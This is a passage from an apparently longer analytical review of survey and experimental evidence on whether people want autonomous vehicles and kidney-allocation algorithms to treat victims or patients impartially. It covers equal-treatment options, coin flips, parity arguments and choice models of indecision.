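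Keswani and colleagues report no test for circular preferences, in which someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Their six repeated dilemmas could not have revealed any, because no patient appears in more than one of them. The kidney exchange study by Freedman and colleagues was better suited to such a test, because each participant judged every pair of the eight profiles, and a circle could appear in any of the 56 possible sets of three. But each participant judged each pair only once, so the study cannot show whether a circle would recur if the same person chose again.

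## What do people choose when a machine may treat the victims alike?

Moral Machine users who want a self-driving car to ignore gender must still choose whether it saves the man or the woman, and a model fitted to their answers will treat gender as something the car should consider. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this forced choice had produced some of the Moral Machine's results. They asked new participants simplified versions of its questions and let some participants ask for equal treatment.

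### Equal treatment as a third option

In their first study, Bigman and Gray asked 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom how self-driving cars should be programmed. Each of the eight questions concerned a single feature, such as age or gender, whereas the Moral Machine's crashes varied several features at once. One group of 1,129 people had only two options, for example killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

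Of the people who had to choose, 87.7% would save women rather than men, but of those who could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was less popular for age and for the number of lives, according to figures from the supplementary tables cited in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024). The last column of the table comes from a second study with different wording.

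| Feature | Forced choice | Chose equal treatment, first wording | Chose equal treatment, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 88% save women | 98% | 93% |
| Age | 96% save children | 77% | 61% |
| Number of lives | Over 99% save more | 40% | 18% |

The two groups in the first study were different people, so their answers do not show that anyone contradicted themselves. One person could also give both answers without contradiction if they ranked equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men third. They would save women when forced to choose between women and men, and pick equal treatment when it was offered. Adding an option changes the question, so procedure invariance does not require the answers to match. But a survey that offers only a person's second and third choices cannot identify the first.

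However, the forced answers were not arbitrary. If the two groups had similar views, about 98% of the forced group would also have preferred equal treatment. If those people had chosen at random, about half would have saved men, but 88% of the group saved women. Most people therefore seem to have a leaning that they would rather the car did not act on. The leaning may be slight, because a question about gender alone counts everyone who leans towards women, however weakly. In the Moral Machine, where the victims also differed in other ways, women's chance of being spared was only 12 percentage points higher than men's.

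Bigman and Gray excluded 647 people who failed an attention check. One check asked participants whether they had been able to choose equal treatment, so it removed people who had overlooked that option and probably raised the share who chose it. The exclusions cannot explain the result for gender. Even if everyone excluded from the gender group had favoured one sex, about 80% of the group would still have chosen equal treatment, assuming about 1,500 people started in it.

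### An option that did not mention killing

The Moral Machine team (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, which made the third more attractive. A car that treats children and elderly people equally could also be described as one that kills them indiscriminately, and fewer people might choose it under that description. Some participants may have assumed that nobody would die. This would help explain why 40% chose to treat a smaller and a larger group equally, although some of them may sincerely object to weighing lives by number.

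Bigman and Gray had tried to rule out this problem in their second study, with 843 Americans. They reworded the third option so that the car would decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering, for example, whether the person was a man or a woman. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But as Awad and colleagues note, on half of the questions the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. The most popular answer on jaywalking changed, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who obeyed the law.

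The wording may not account for the whole drop, because the participants also differed. The first study used British and American samples that roughly matched the population, while the second recruited Americans with an average age of 35 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Randomly assigning the two wordings within one sample would have isolated the effect of the wording. Support for equality fell by only 5 points for gender, compared with 16 for age and 22 for the number of lives. The wording seems to matter less when people see little reason to treat the victims differently.

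### A choice between whole cars

In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on the structure of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other car's decisions also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes.

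This was also a forced choice, and it bundled several features. Someone who wanted the car to use age but not gender or status had to accept all three or reject all three. In the second study, 38.8% of participants would save the young over the elderly, but only 10.1% of those in the third chose the car that used age along with the other features. The samples differed, but the gap suggests that many people who would favour a child rejected this car because of its other features. The vote is strong evidence against a car that ranks people by all these features, but much weaker evidence against one that uses only age.

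### What the Moral Machine's sliders show

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from Moral Machine users who could choose equal treatment. After their 13 dilemmas, users who agreed to help explain their decisions saw nine sliders, one for each dimension. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and putting it in the middle meant valuing them equally. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on their answers.

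Of the users who saw the page, 585,531 (more than 99%) moved at least one slider. The final slider positions still showed strong preferences for saving humans, more lives, younger people and law-abiding pedestrians. The middle was the most common position on the sliders for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, where the Moral Machine had found only weak preferences.

Social status was the exception. In the dilemmas, high-status characters had an advantage of 35 percentage points, as large as the advantage for characters who obeyed the law, but the most common position on the slider was equality. Awad and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign of an implicit bias that users would probably not want a car to act on.

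The 99% figure is less informative than it sounds. Almost everyone (581,496 users) moved one particular slider, but only about a third (190,862) moved the least-adjusted one. Moving a slider also does not prove a change of mind. The starting positions were rough estimates from a few answers, so a user might have been correcting the estimate without regretting any of those answers. Some users may have moved a slider further from the middle.

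Leaving a slider near one end does not prove a firm preference either. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that users may have been reluctant to contradict the choices they had just made. This could partly explain why slider users still tended to favour the young, while 61% of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted the car to ignore age. The result for status is more convincing because a wish to be consistent would have made that result less likely.

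Awad and colleagues also argue that users who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it in their answers. For example, they could have saved the larger group where the numbers differed and otherwise kept the car on course. If most users had done this, the Moral Machine results would have shown a strong preference for staying on course, but this preference was the weakest of the nine, at 6 percentage points.

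Few users are likely to have answered this way, but many more may have wanted a car that ignores personal features. In Bigman and Gray's first study, the group forced to choose strongly favoured women, although nearly everyone in it would probably have preferred equal treatment. When people have to choose between a man and a woman, they seem to answer the question as asked rather than look for a way to express indifference.

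### Impartiality needs a second rule

Setting a slider to the middle does not specify whom a car should hit. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equality" is too vague a term for what people want. They propose "impartiality" instead, meaning that the decision disregards the victims' personal characteristics. Following the philosopher Bernard Gert, they define impartiality as purely negative, so it rules out certain reasons for choosing a victim but does not determine which victim to choose.

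Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving forbids a car's system from weighing people by personal characteristics when a crash is bound to harm one person or another. That prohibition alone does not determine which of them the car should hit.

A car could follow any of several rules for treating victims alike. The table applies some of them to three crashes based on cases that Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman discuss. In the first, the car will hit a woman unless it swerves and hits a man. In the second, it will hit three people unless it swerves and hits one. In the third, it will hit a mother and her child unless it swerves left, killing only the child, or right, killing only the mother.

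| Rule | Woman or man | Three people or one | Mother and child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | The woman dies | Three die | Both die |
| Choose an option at random | Each has a 50% risk | Two deaths on average | 1.33 deaths on average |
| Save the most lives | No answer | One dies | Swerve, but in no particular direction |
| Save the most lives, then choose at random | Each has a 50% risk | One dies | Each has a 50% risk |

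A car could also alternate, hitting the man in one such crash and the woman in the next. All these rules are impartial, but not all of them give each person an equal chance of surviving. If the car always stays on course, the woman in the first crash is certain to die, though not because she is a woman. People who agree that gender should not count may still disagree about whether this is fair.

### Inaction, random choice or alternation

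Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman tested three of these rules on 102 people in 2023. Each participant judged nine dilemmas in which the car had to hit a man or a woman, a doctor or a homeless person, or a child or an elderly person. Two of the options specified who would be hit. The third was an impartial rule, which was inaction in one version of each dilemma, random choice in another and alternation in the third.

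Participants chose the impartial option in 68% of their answers. They chose it 76% of the time when it was inaction, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation. Inaction was significantly more popular than either of the other two. Choices varied even more with how the victims differed. Participants chose the impartial option in 90% of answers about gender, 74% about social status and 41% about age.

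Participants never compared the three rules directly. Inaction was the most attractive in that people were least likely to reject it and name a victim. Because the same people judged every version, the figures imply that at least 9% of answers switched from impartiality to a named victim when random choice replaced inaction. Such a switch is also consistent, since someone can prefer staying on course to saving the child, and saving the child to leaving the matter to chance.

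Some people may have chosen inaction not out of impartiality but because, as Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman suggest, it means nobody deliberately decides to kill anyone. Experiments by Meder and colleagues support this explanation. Participants decided whether a car should stay in its lane and risk hitting a pedestrian, or swerve and risk hitting a bystander. They favoured staying in the lane even when both risks were equal, according to *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* adds that people found staying in the lane acceptable even when it did not minimise the expected harm. The experiments varied the risk of a collision rather than the victims' age or gender, so people seem to like inaction even when neither option favours one kind of person.

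The result for age is harder to reconcile with the earlier studies. Only 41% of answers were impartial about age, compared with 77% and 61% in Bigman and Gray's studies. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman think the framing may explain the difference, because Bigman and Gray asked people directly about equal treatment or ignoring age, while participants in the later study had to accept a concrete rule. People probably find it easier to agree that age should not matter than to accept that cars should take turns killing children and elderly people.

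People who save a child over an adult may not see this as rejecting equality. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* distinguishes egalitarian treatment, which forbids using age, from egalitarian consideration, which allows it because a younger person has more years of well-being to lose. In its virtual-reality experiment, where participants drove towards two people and had to hit one, about 90% saved a child over an adult or an elderly person. Counting everyone's remaining years equally favours the child but gives no comparable reason to favour a doctor over a homeless person. This may be why the three descriptions of equal treatment produced different answers for age (77%, 61% and 41%) but similar ones for gender (98%, 93% and 90%).

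### Support for random choice

Other researchers have presented random choice as the natural alternative to picking a victim. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman discuss a study by De Freitas and Cikara (2021), which found that people felt more moral outrage at a car programmed to deliberately kill members of one group, such as the old or the young, than at one programmed to choose its victims at random. This was true even when participants did not favour the group. Paulo and colleagues think people accepted random choice because it was the only impartial option available.

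A desire for impartiality does not explain all the evidence. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, asked 389 Americans about an empty self-driving car that must kill either one pedestrian or two. Participants knew nothing else about the pedestrians, so a car that killed one to save two would already be impartial. Yet 30.6% wanted the car to choose at random, which raises the expected number of deaths from 1 to 1.5. They must have wanted something besides impartiality, such as an equal chance for everyone or a way to avoid choosing.

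The same team also ran a laboratory experiment with real losses. Students in Germany earned an average of €8.70 each for a tedious task. Some of them then had to decide whether one other participant or two others would lose their earnings, or let a computer decide with equal odds. Of the 50 people whose decisions had real consequences, 46% chose the random draw. In a hypothetical version, 34.6% of 52 people did. With such small groups, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment shows that some people choose a random draw even when the losses are real.

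Random choice was more popular when the better outcome was unclear. In a hospital scenario, an algorithm could send a specialist to a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or to a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. Of 372 Americans, 51.1% wanted a random draw, 32.0% would have let the younger patient die and 16.9% the older one. Some people may have chosen the draw because they thought neither patient had a stronger claim, and others because they could not decide.

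Bodenschatz and colleagues argue that people chose the draw for moral reasons and not to avoid a decision. They asked 72 other students to rate how moral each decision in the laboratory experiment was. Half gave the highest rating to the person who used the random draw, and 46% to the person who made one participant lose money instead of two. These ratings show that many observers respect random choice, but they do not show why the deciders used it, because someone who wanted to avoid responsibility would also have chosen the draw. The design did rule out one form of avoidance, because the deciders knew they would find out who had lost money and so could not use the draw to stay ignorant of the result.

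People can also consider random choice just without wanting a machine to use it. In a survey of 330 people reported in *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?*, respondents judged random decisions the most just and morally right, but slightly more of them preferred decisions based on ethical rules.

Random choice might also make car buyers less reluctant to accept a car that could sacrifice them. *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (Bodenschatz, 2025) considers it as a compromise between minimising deaths and protecting the owner. In the imaginary town described earlier, each resident's risk of death would be 1 in a million if every car minimised deaths, 5.5 in a million if every car chose at random, and 10 in a million if every car protected its owner. Random choice would give residents a chance of being spared by their own car, but their overall risk would be 5.5 times as high as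 with cars that minimise deaths.

### A refusal to decide or a moral position?

The 102 participants in the 2025 study chose the impartial option in 90% of their answers about gender, but in most of their answers about age they named a victim instead. If they had chosen equal treatment only to escape an unpleasant decision, they should have done so whatever distinguished the victims. The impartial options also described rules for hitting someone, so participants would have found it hard to imagine that everyone would survive.

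For gender, choosing equal treatment therefore mostly reflects the moral position that the car must not take gender into account. The evidence is nearly as strong for fitness and social status. But this position doesn't settle what the car should do instead, and people's answers to that question depend more on which rule they are offered. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that people may prefer to leave such decisions to experts, an option that Bigman and Gray did not offer.

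Most people want the car to save more lives, but a substantial minority chooses equal treatment or a random draw, and it is not clear how many of them are refusing to decide. Results on age, by contrast, depend on how researchers describe the impartial option. With one description, a large majority wants the car to ignore age, while with another, a majority would save the child, so neither result can be treated as the public's settled view.

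People with a firm position should also give the same answer when asked again on another day, but none of these researchers repeated the question. The near agreement on gender limits how much individuals can waver. If the overall share stays at 97.9% and people's two answers are independent, at most 2 × 0.979 × 0.021, or about 4%, would switch between equal treatment and another answer. With the second wording, the limit is 14%. For age, where 61.1% chose to ignore the feature, the limit is 48%, so the same result could come from a public with firm but opposing views or from individuals who keep changing their minds.

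## What does it mean when someone declines to choose?

In surveys that ask which of two patients should get a kidney, the closest option to equal treatment is a coin flip. McElfresh and colleagues offered this option to some respondents. Their survey described patients only by age, drinking and dependent children, and warned that whoever missed out was likely to die within a year. A respondent could choose the coin flip for any of several reasons.

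| Reason for flipping | Example |
|---|---|
| The patients are equally deserving | Both are 40, have one child and have one drink a day |
| The patients cannot be compared | One has two children, the other is 20 years younger, and the respondent sees no common scale for the two advantages |
| Both deserve the kidney | Both are 30, have two children and hardly drink |
| Neither deserves the kidney | Both are 70, have no children and have five drinks a day |
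| Each patient is better in some respect | One is younger and the other drinks less, so either choice means giving something up |
| A lottery is fairer | One is slightly younger, but the respondent thinks both should have an equal chance |
| The decision is not the respondent's to make | The respondent thinks that nobody should "play God" with two lives |

Respondents' reasons for declining to choose matter to anyone designing a machine. If they think the patients are equally deserving, the machine can pick either one. If they think a lottery is fairer, it has to hold a real lottery, and if they think doctors should decide, it should leave the decision to doctors.

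Much of the evidence for these reasons comes from studies of shopping. McElfresh and colleagues cite some in which people put off choosing because no product was good enough, because two products were both very attractive, or because neither was better in every way. But a shopper can leave with nothing, whereas a coin flip still gives the kidney to one of the two patients, so respondents who think neither deserves it have no answer that fits their view.

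Even people who call the patients equal may not mean exactly equal. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, one participant tried to give each patient points, found that they seemed "equal" and struggled to choose. If the points had captured everything that mattered, either patient would have been acceptable. But the participant wanted more information, which suggests they were unsure who had the better claim.

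### Equal, incomparable or on a par

Philosophers have a test for whether two options are exactly equal, known as the small-improvement argument. Suppose that Patient A would gain 10 years of life and has three children, while Patient B would gain 20 years and has none. The argument has three premises:

1. Neither A nor B has the better claim.
2. A+, who is just like A but would gain one extra month, has a better claim than A.
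3. A+ does not have a better claim than B.

If A and B were exactly equal, anyone with a better claim than A would also have a better claim than B. A respondent who accepts all three premises therefore cannot think A and B are equal.

*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) traces the argument to Ronald de Sousa and notes that it was later used by Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who went on to co-write several of the kidney studies. These philosophers took the argument to show that some options cannot be compared. Chang disagrees, because this conclusion assumes that one of two comparable things must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. Chang proposes a fourth possibility, that they are "on a par".

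Chang supports this with a second argument, which also applies to patients. If we shorten Patient A's expected gain one month at a time until only one month is left, Patient B clearly has the better claim, so the two can be compared. Changing one feature by a month surely cannot make two comparable patients incomparable. We can therefore add the months back one at a time, and the original A must be comparable with B too. Since neither is better and they are not equal, they are on a par.

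Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument may be a sorites, like the argument that a single grain must be a heap because removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Chang anticipated the objection, but Elson argues that Chang's defence overlooks another way the argument could be a sorites.

Philosophers define "incommensurable" and "incomparable" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good, and incomparable only if no positive relation of value holds between them. By these definitions, patients on a par would be incommensurable but comparable.

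A simpler explanation for accepting the three premises may be that the respondent doesn't know who has the better claim. Chang replies that this cannot explain every case. Someone can taste a coffee and a tea, find neither better, and still find neither better when the tea is slightly more fragrant, even though they know everything relevant about their own tastes. This reply is less convincing for kidneys, because a survey respondent knows only a few facts about each patient. Another possibility is that "better" is too vague to settle the comparison, and *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test cannot distinguish this vagueness from incomparability.

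A coin flip looks the same in all these cases. But if the patients are on a par or incomparable, giving them equal priority scores misrepresents the respondent's view, because equal scores imply that one extra month should decide who gets the kidney. More generally, Chang says that standard utility functions may be unable to represent preferences if parity exists.

### Three drinks or four

McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Across their studies, people who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most people flipped a coin when they had that option. The survey, however, listed drinks per day, and an extra drink a day is a less trivial difference than an extra drink a week.

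At first sight, the patients cannot be equal, because nearly all forced choices favor the same one. Incomparability and parity don't explain the coin flips either, since the heavier drinker has no advantage to offset the extra drink. The two patients correspond to A+ and A in the small-improvement argument, where A+ is supposed to be obviously better.

People who flip here may think one drink is too small a difference to decide who lives. They may also regard the patients as equally deserving and use drinking only when they have to choose, as most people seemed to do with gender in the crash dilemmas. Chang insists that things can be compared only in some respect, such as creativity or beauty. Here, the lighter drinker could be a slightly better medical prospect without being more deserving.

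A survey could separate some of the reasons by asking about all three pairs in the argument and offering a coin flip each time.

| Reason for flipping | A or B | A+ or B | A+ or A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients are exactly equal | Coin | A+ | A+ |
| They are incomparable or on a par, or the respondent is unsure | Coin | Coin | A+ |
| A lottery is fairer, or someone else should decide | Coin | Coin | Coin |

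Someone who ignores differences as small as a month would also flip all three times, so the improvement must be large enough to matter but too small to outweigh the other patient's advantages.

McElfresh and colleagues argue that forcing people to choose which patient gets a kidney may bias the answers against those who drink more than average. A model fitted to the forced answers would nearly always give the kidney to the lighter drinker, even though most people would have given both patients an equal chance.

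### What undecided people do when they have to choose

In their first study, McElfresh and colleagues showed 15 pairs of patients, in the same order, to two groups of Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could flip a coin instead. The team called the patient with more votes in each pair the majority patient and the other the minority patient. The majority patient was the same in both groups for every pair.

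| | Coin flip allowed | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the majority patient | 581 | 751 |
| Votes for the minority patient | 74 | 149 |
| Coin flips | 275 | none |
| Total answers | 930 | 900 |

People flipped the coin in 30% of their answers. A researcher who wants only votes for patients could drop these answers, but this assumes that undecided people would have split the same way as everyone else. It would give the minority patients 74 of 655 votes, or 11.3%. Counting each flip as half a vote for each patient assumes that undecided people would have chosen at random, and gives the minority patients 211.5 of 930 votes, or 22.7%. When people had to choose, the minority patients got 16.6% of the votes, and the differences from both estimates were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

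The results also allow an estimate of what the undecided people would have done. Suppose that the two groups were otherwise alike, and that offering a coin changed only the answers of those who used it. If x is the share of coin-flippers who would have chosen the minority patient when forced, then

149/900 = 74/930 + (275/930) × x

This gives x = 0.29, so undecided people would have split about 71 to 29 in favour of the majority patients. They leaned the same way as everyone else, but less strongly. If all the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. The true margin is probably wider because each person gave 15 answers. The significance tests overstate the certainty for the same reason.

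The average also hides large differences between questions. The table applies the same calculation to the three questions with the most coin flips. (The paper prints 2 flips for the first question, but the totals require 26.)

| Question | Coin flips, out of 62 | Forced votes, majority to minority | Estimated split of undecided people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth | 35 | 54 to 6 | 97 to 3 |
| Thirteenth | 29 | 55 to 5 | 96 to 4 |
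| First | 26 | 38 to 22 | 32 to 68 |

These splits are very rough, with about 60 people per group. On the tenth question, most people flipped the coin, but nearly everyone picked the same patient when forced to choose. McElfresh and colleagues describe the same pattern for three drinks and four. On the first question, the undecided people seem to have leaned towards the minority patient, though some may still have been getting used to the task. No single rule for converting coin flips into votes would suit both questions.

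McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people can be undecided even between patients who aren't equivalent. The votes show that people who choose a coin flip can still lean toward one patient. But the votes don't rule out that people flip only when the patients seem close, because someone could flip a coin on a close call and, when forced to choose, pick the patient who seems slightly better. Ruling this out would require estimating how far apart each respondent considers the patients.

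### When a lottery is fairer

Philosophers have mostly discussed coin flips in cases where the options are perfectly symmetrical. In the best-known example, *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will die and threatens to kill both if she refuses. Any reason for saving one child applies equally to the other. According to McElfresh and colleagues, many philosophers accept a coin flip in such cases. It gives each child an equal chance, and the mother doesn't have to invent a reason for preferring one.

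The argument is weaker when the claims differ. If one patient would gain 20 years and the other 10, a coin flip yields 15 years on average, 5 fewer than always choosing the first patient. Someone might accept this loss to give the second patient a chance. They might prefer a weighted lottery, such as one that gives the first patient a two-thirds chance and yields 16.7 years on average. A survey that offers only a fair coin cannot show that preference.

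Charging people for the lottery can help to separate a desire for randomness from indifference. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) in which people chose between two gambles, one with known odds and one with unknown odds, or let a random device choose for them. Half used the device more than once. In a follow-up, about half of these repeat users were never willing to pay a small amount for it, while about a third always were. A kidney survey could ask whether people would still flip the coin if holding the draw shortened the winner's life by a month. An indifferent person should then name a patient, while someone who values an equal chance might still flip the coin.

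Some people may also change their answers because they want the choice to be random. Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) in which people faced the same choice several times, gave different answers and were often willing to pay a little to have the choice made at random. Someone who would like a lottery between two patients but has to name one could approximate it by choosing Patient A on one day and Patient B on another, which would be recorded as instability in the kidney retests.

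### "Do not play God"

People may also flip a coin to avoid responsibility. One participant in the kidney interviews liked the idea of letting a computer do "the cold math", to avoid feeling regret or guilt. But this participant also wanted the computer to weigh the criteria fairly, which a coin can't do. Wanting to avoid responsibility is therefore a different motive from wanting a random outcome, though a coin flip can satisfy both.

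Some people may believe they have no right to decide. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "Do not play God" a rule of thumb behind much moral disapproval of interfering with nature. Waytz and Young (2019) note that behavioural scientists have largely ignored it.

In *Moral choices*, Gangemi and Mancini (2013) tested the idea in two preliminary studies of the trolley problem. Participants who would not divert the trolley said they did not want to interfere with the "natural order". Cues that reduced the bystander's freedom to decide, such as the presence of an authority, made people prefer inaction. For some people the principle may be literally religious. *Is saving lives your task or God's?* reports that beliefs about divine and human responsibility distinguish religious people who prefer inaction from those who object to causing harm directly.

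*Do not play God* (Mancini and Mancini, 2015) defines the principle more broadly, as a rule against making decisions beyond one's rank or role. The researchers made 75 postgraduates in Rome feel either pride or one of two kinds of guilt, then asked them to accept or reject divisions of money on behalf of someone else. Rejecting an offer left both sides with nothing. People who felt guilty about breaking a moral rule accepted more of the moderately unfair offers than proud people did, although they judged the offers no fairer. The researchers think this kind of guilt made people feel less entitled to intervene. But they moved ten participants to different groups based on the emotions those participants reported, so the groups were no longer fully random.

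These results don't transfer directly to kidneys. A bystander can do nothing and let the trolley take its course, but someone has to decide where a donated kidney goes. A coin flip may be the closest substitute for staying out of the decision, but neither team offered one. Researchers could test for this motive by asking people who choose the coin flip whether they would accept a doctor's decision instead.

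### Does forcing a choice make people less consistent?

If undecided people have to choose anyway, they may contradict themselves more often. Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested this with headsets in two experiments at the University of St Andrews. Participants saw every combination of two or more headsets from a set of five, which made 26 menus. One group of 128 people had to pick a headset from every menu, while 154 others could answer "I'm not choosing now".

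The choices had real consequences. At the end, the computer drew one menu for each participant, who made a final choice from it. One participant in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had put off choosing from that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Winners who switched to a different headset paid more.

About a third of the people who could put off choosing did so at least once, and they did so on roughly half of the menus. The researchers then checked whether the choices people did make could all come from a single ranking of the headsets. Picking headset X over Y from one menu and Y over X from another would rule this out.

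| Participants with no contradictions | Forced to choose | Free to put off choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 57% | 71% |
| Most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

The overall difference was statistically significant when the team combined the two experiments (p = 0.018), but not in either alone. It came mainly from people who described themselves as indecisive in a questionnaire, as one would expect if forcing a choice makes hesitant people contradict themselves.

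However, people who skip menus also have fewer chances to contradict themselves. The team estimated this effect by simulating random choices on the menus where each person had made a choice. The simulated choices were free of contradictions 9.8% of the time in the other group and almost never in the forced group. Subtracting these rates from the observed ones leaves 57.0% for the forced group and 60.9% for the other, which shrinks the gap from 14 percentage points to 4. The figures for indecisive people do not include this correction.

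Practice also reduced the difference. Forced participants became more consistent as they went through the menus, and leaving out everyone's first five choices cut the uncorrected gap to 8 points. In a third experiment, with pairs of money lotteries, the forced and unforced groups did not differ significantly overall. A kidney survey is more like these two-option choices than like the headset menus.

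The headset results suggest that declining to choose can reflect an incomplete ranking. For 81% of those who put off at least one choice, the best-fitting model was one in which people choose only when one option beats all the others. Respondents in kidney dilemmas would behave the same way if they found some patients incomparable or on a par. But they may also flip a coin because they think the patients deserve an equal chance, or that choosing between them exceeds their authority. Shoppers have no such reasons to put off choosing a headset, so the model may explain a smaller share of the coin flips.

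The experiments also measured contradictions between people's choices from different menus, not whether people changed their answers to the same question. To find out whether a coin option would make kidney answers more stable, researchers would have to repeat dilemmas with and without it. They would also need a correction like the one for skipped menus. If people flipped the coin mainly on contested dilemmas, where they waver most, their remaining answers would look steadier even if the option didn't affect how they chose between the patients.

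## How can indecision be modelled as data?

A survey that offers a coin flip records three possible answers, but the Bradley–Terry model allows for only two. McElfresh and colleagues extended the model to include the coin flip. They also expressed several reasons for declining to choose as formulas, to check which formula best fits a person's answers.

### Three competing responses

Each patient still has a priority score, u(A) or u(B). Each possible response now has a score too: S₁ for choosing Patient A, S₂ for choosing Patient B and S₀ for flipping the coin. When someone faces a dilemma, random error shifts each response score separately, and the person gives the response with the highest total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard assumption in choice models, the chance of a coin flip is

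P(coin) = e^S₀ / (e^S₀ + e^S₁ + e^S₂)

The chance of choosing Patient A has e^S₁ as the numerator instead, and the chance of choosing Patient B has e^S₂. If S₁ and S₂ are the two priority scores and there is no option to flip a coin, this is the Bradley–Terry model again.

The team proposed five ways of setting the scores. Each has a threshold, λ, which they fitted along with the weights to the person's answers. The table leaves out S₂, which is the same as S₁ with the patients swapped.

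| Model | Score for choosing A (S₁) | Score for the coin (S₀) | The person tends to flip when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | u(A) − u(B) | λ | the patients' priority scores are close |
| Max-δ | u(A) − u(B) | twice the gap between u(A) and u(B), minus λ | the priority scores are far apart |
| Min-U | u(A) | λ | neither patient has a high priority score |
| Max-U | u(A) | twice the lower priority score, minus λ | both patients have high priority scores |
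| Dom | A's smallest advantage on any feature | λ | neither patient is clearly ahead on every feature |

In Dom, a feature on which Patient A is behind counts as a negative advantage, so one such feature is enough to make S₁ negative. Max-δ is the least intuitive of the five models, because it is hard to see why someone would flip a coin when one patient is clearly better. McElfresh and colleagues included it for completeness. None of the models directly represents people who flip because they consider lotteries fair or think that the decision isn't theirs to make.

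Suppose that Patient A has a priority score of 1, Patient B has 0.2, and λ is 0.5. Under Min-δ, the three scores are S₁ = 0.8, S₂ = −0.8 and S₀ = 0.5, so the chance of a coin flip is

e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^0.8 + e^−0.8) = 1.65 / (1.65 + 2.23 + 0.45) = 38%

Under Max-δ, S₀ rises to 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1, and the chance of a flip rises to 53%. For Dom, the example assumes that Patient A is ahead by 0.6 and 0.4 on two features and behind by 0.2 on a third, which gives the same overall gap of 0.8.

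| Model | Chooses A | Chooses B | Flips the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | 51% | 10% | 38% |
| Max-δ | 39% | 8% | 53% |
| Min-U | 49% | 22% | 30% |
| Max-U | 56% | 25% | 19% |
| Dom | 27% | 18% | 55% |

If Patient A were instead ahead on all three features, by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance of a flip under Dom would fall to 46%, but the other four models' results would not change.

Because of random error, the thresholds are not strict cutoffs. Without it, someone who follows Min-δ with a threshold of 0.5 would never flip over a gap of 0.8, but with it they flip more than a third of the time.

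The score printed for Max-U also doesn't quite match its description. Without random error, the printed score leads to a flip only if the lower priority score exceeds the threshold by at least the gap between the patients. A proof in the paper's appendix uses different scores, which only require both patients' priority scores to exceed the threshold. With the appendix's scores, the chance of a flip in the example would be 38% instead of 19%.

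### When there is no coin

The same models can describe people who have to choose a patient. McElfresh and colleagues assume that such a person first draws one of the three responses as before. If the draw is a patient, the person gives that answer. If it is the coin, then with probability q the person redraws until a patient comes up, and otherwise picks a patient at random.

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the chances of choosing A, choosing B and flipping when the coin is available. The chance of choosing A when there is no coin is then

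P(A) = p₁ + p₀ × [ q × p₁ / (p₁ + p₂) + (1 − q) × ½ ]

In the Min-δ example, someone who always picks at random when undecided chooses Patient A 71% of the time (51.5% + 38.1% / 2). Someone who always redraws when undecided chooses Patient A 83% of the time (51.5 / (51.5 + 10.4)). Any mixture of the two gives a rate in between.

Because the three chances add up to 1, the formula can also take this form:

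P(A) = q × p₁ / (p₁ + p₂) + (1 − q) × (p₁ + p₀ / 2)

The paper's equation has the two weights the other way round, with q attached to random picking. The appendix repeats the equation next to a flowchart that matches the verbal description, so the equation is probably wrong. Swapping the weights doesn't affect how well the model can fit, but it reverses the meaning of q. A fitted q of 0.2 could mean that the person redraws 20% or 80% of the time.

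If a person always redraws, the coin's score disappears from the formula. Min-δ and Max-δ then make identical predictions, and Min-U and Max-U both become the Bradley–Terry model. Researchers can therefore infer from forced answers why someone would have flipped a coin only if that person sometimes picks at random.

The team's first study, which compared 15 dilemmas with and without a coin, allows a rough check on q. In that study, undecided people would have split about 71 to 29 in favour of the majority patients. The split would be 50 to 50 if they always picked at random, and 89 to 11, the same as among people who named a patient, if they always redrew. The estimate lies about halfway between the two, as if undecided people redrew slightly more than half the time.

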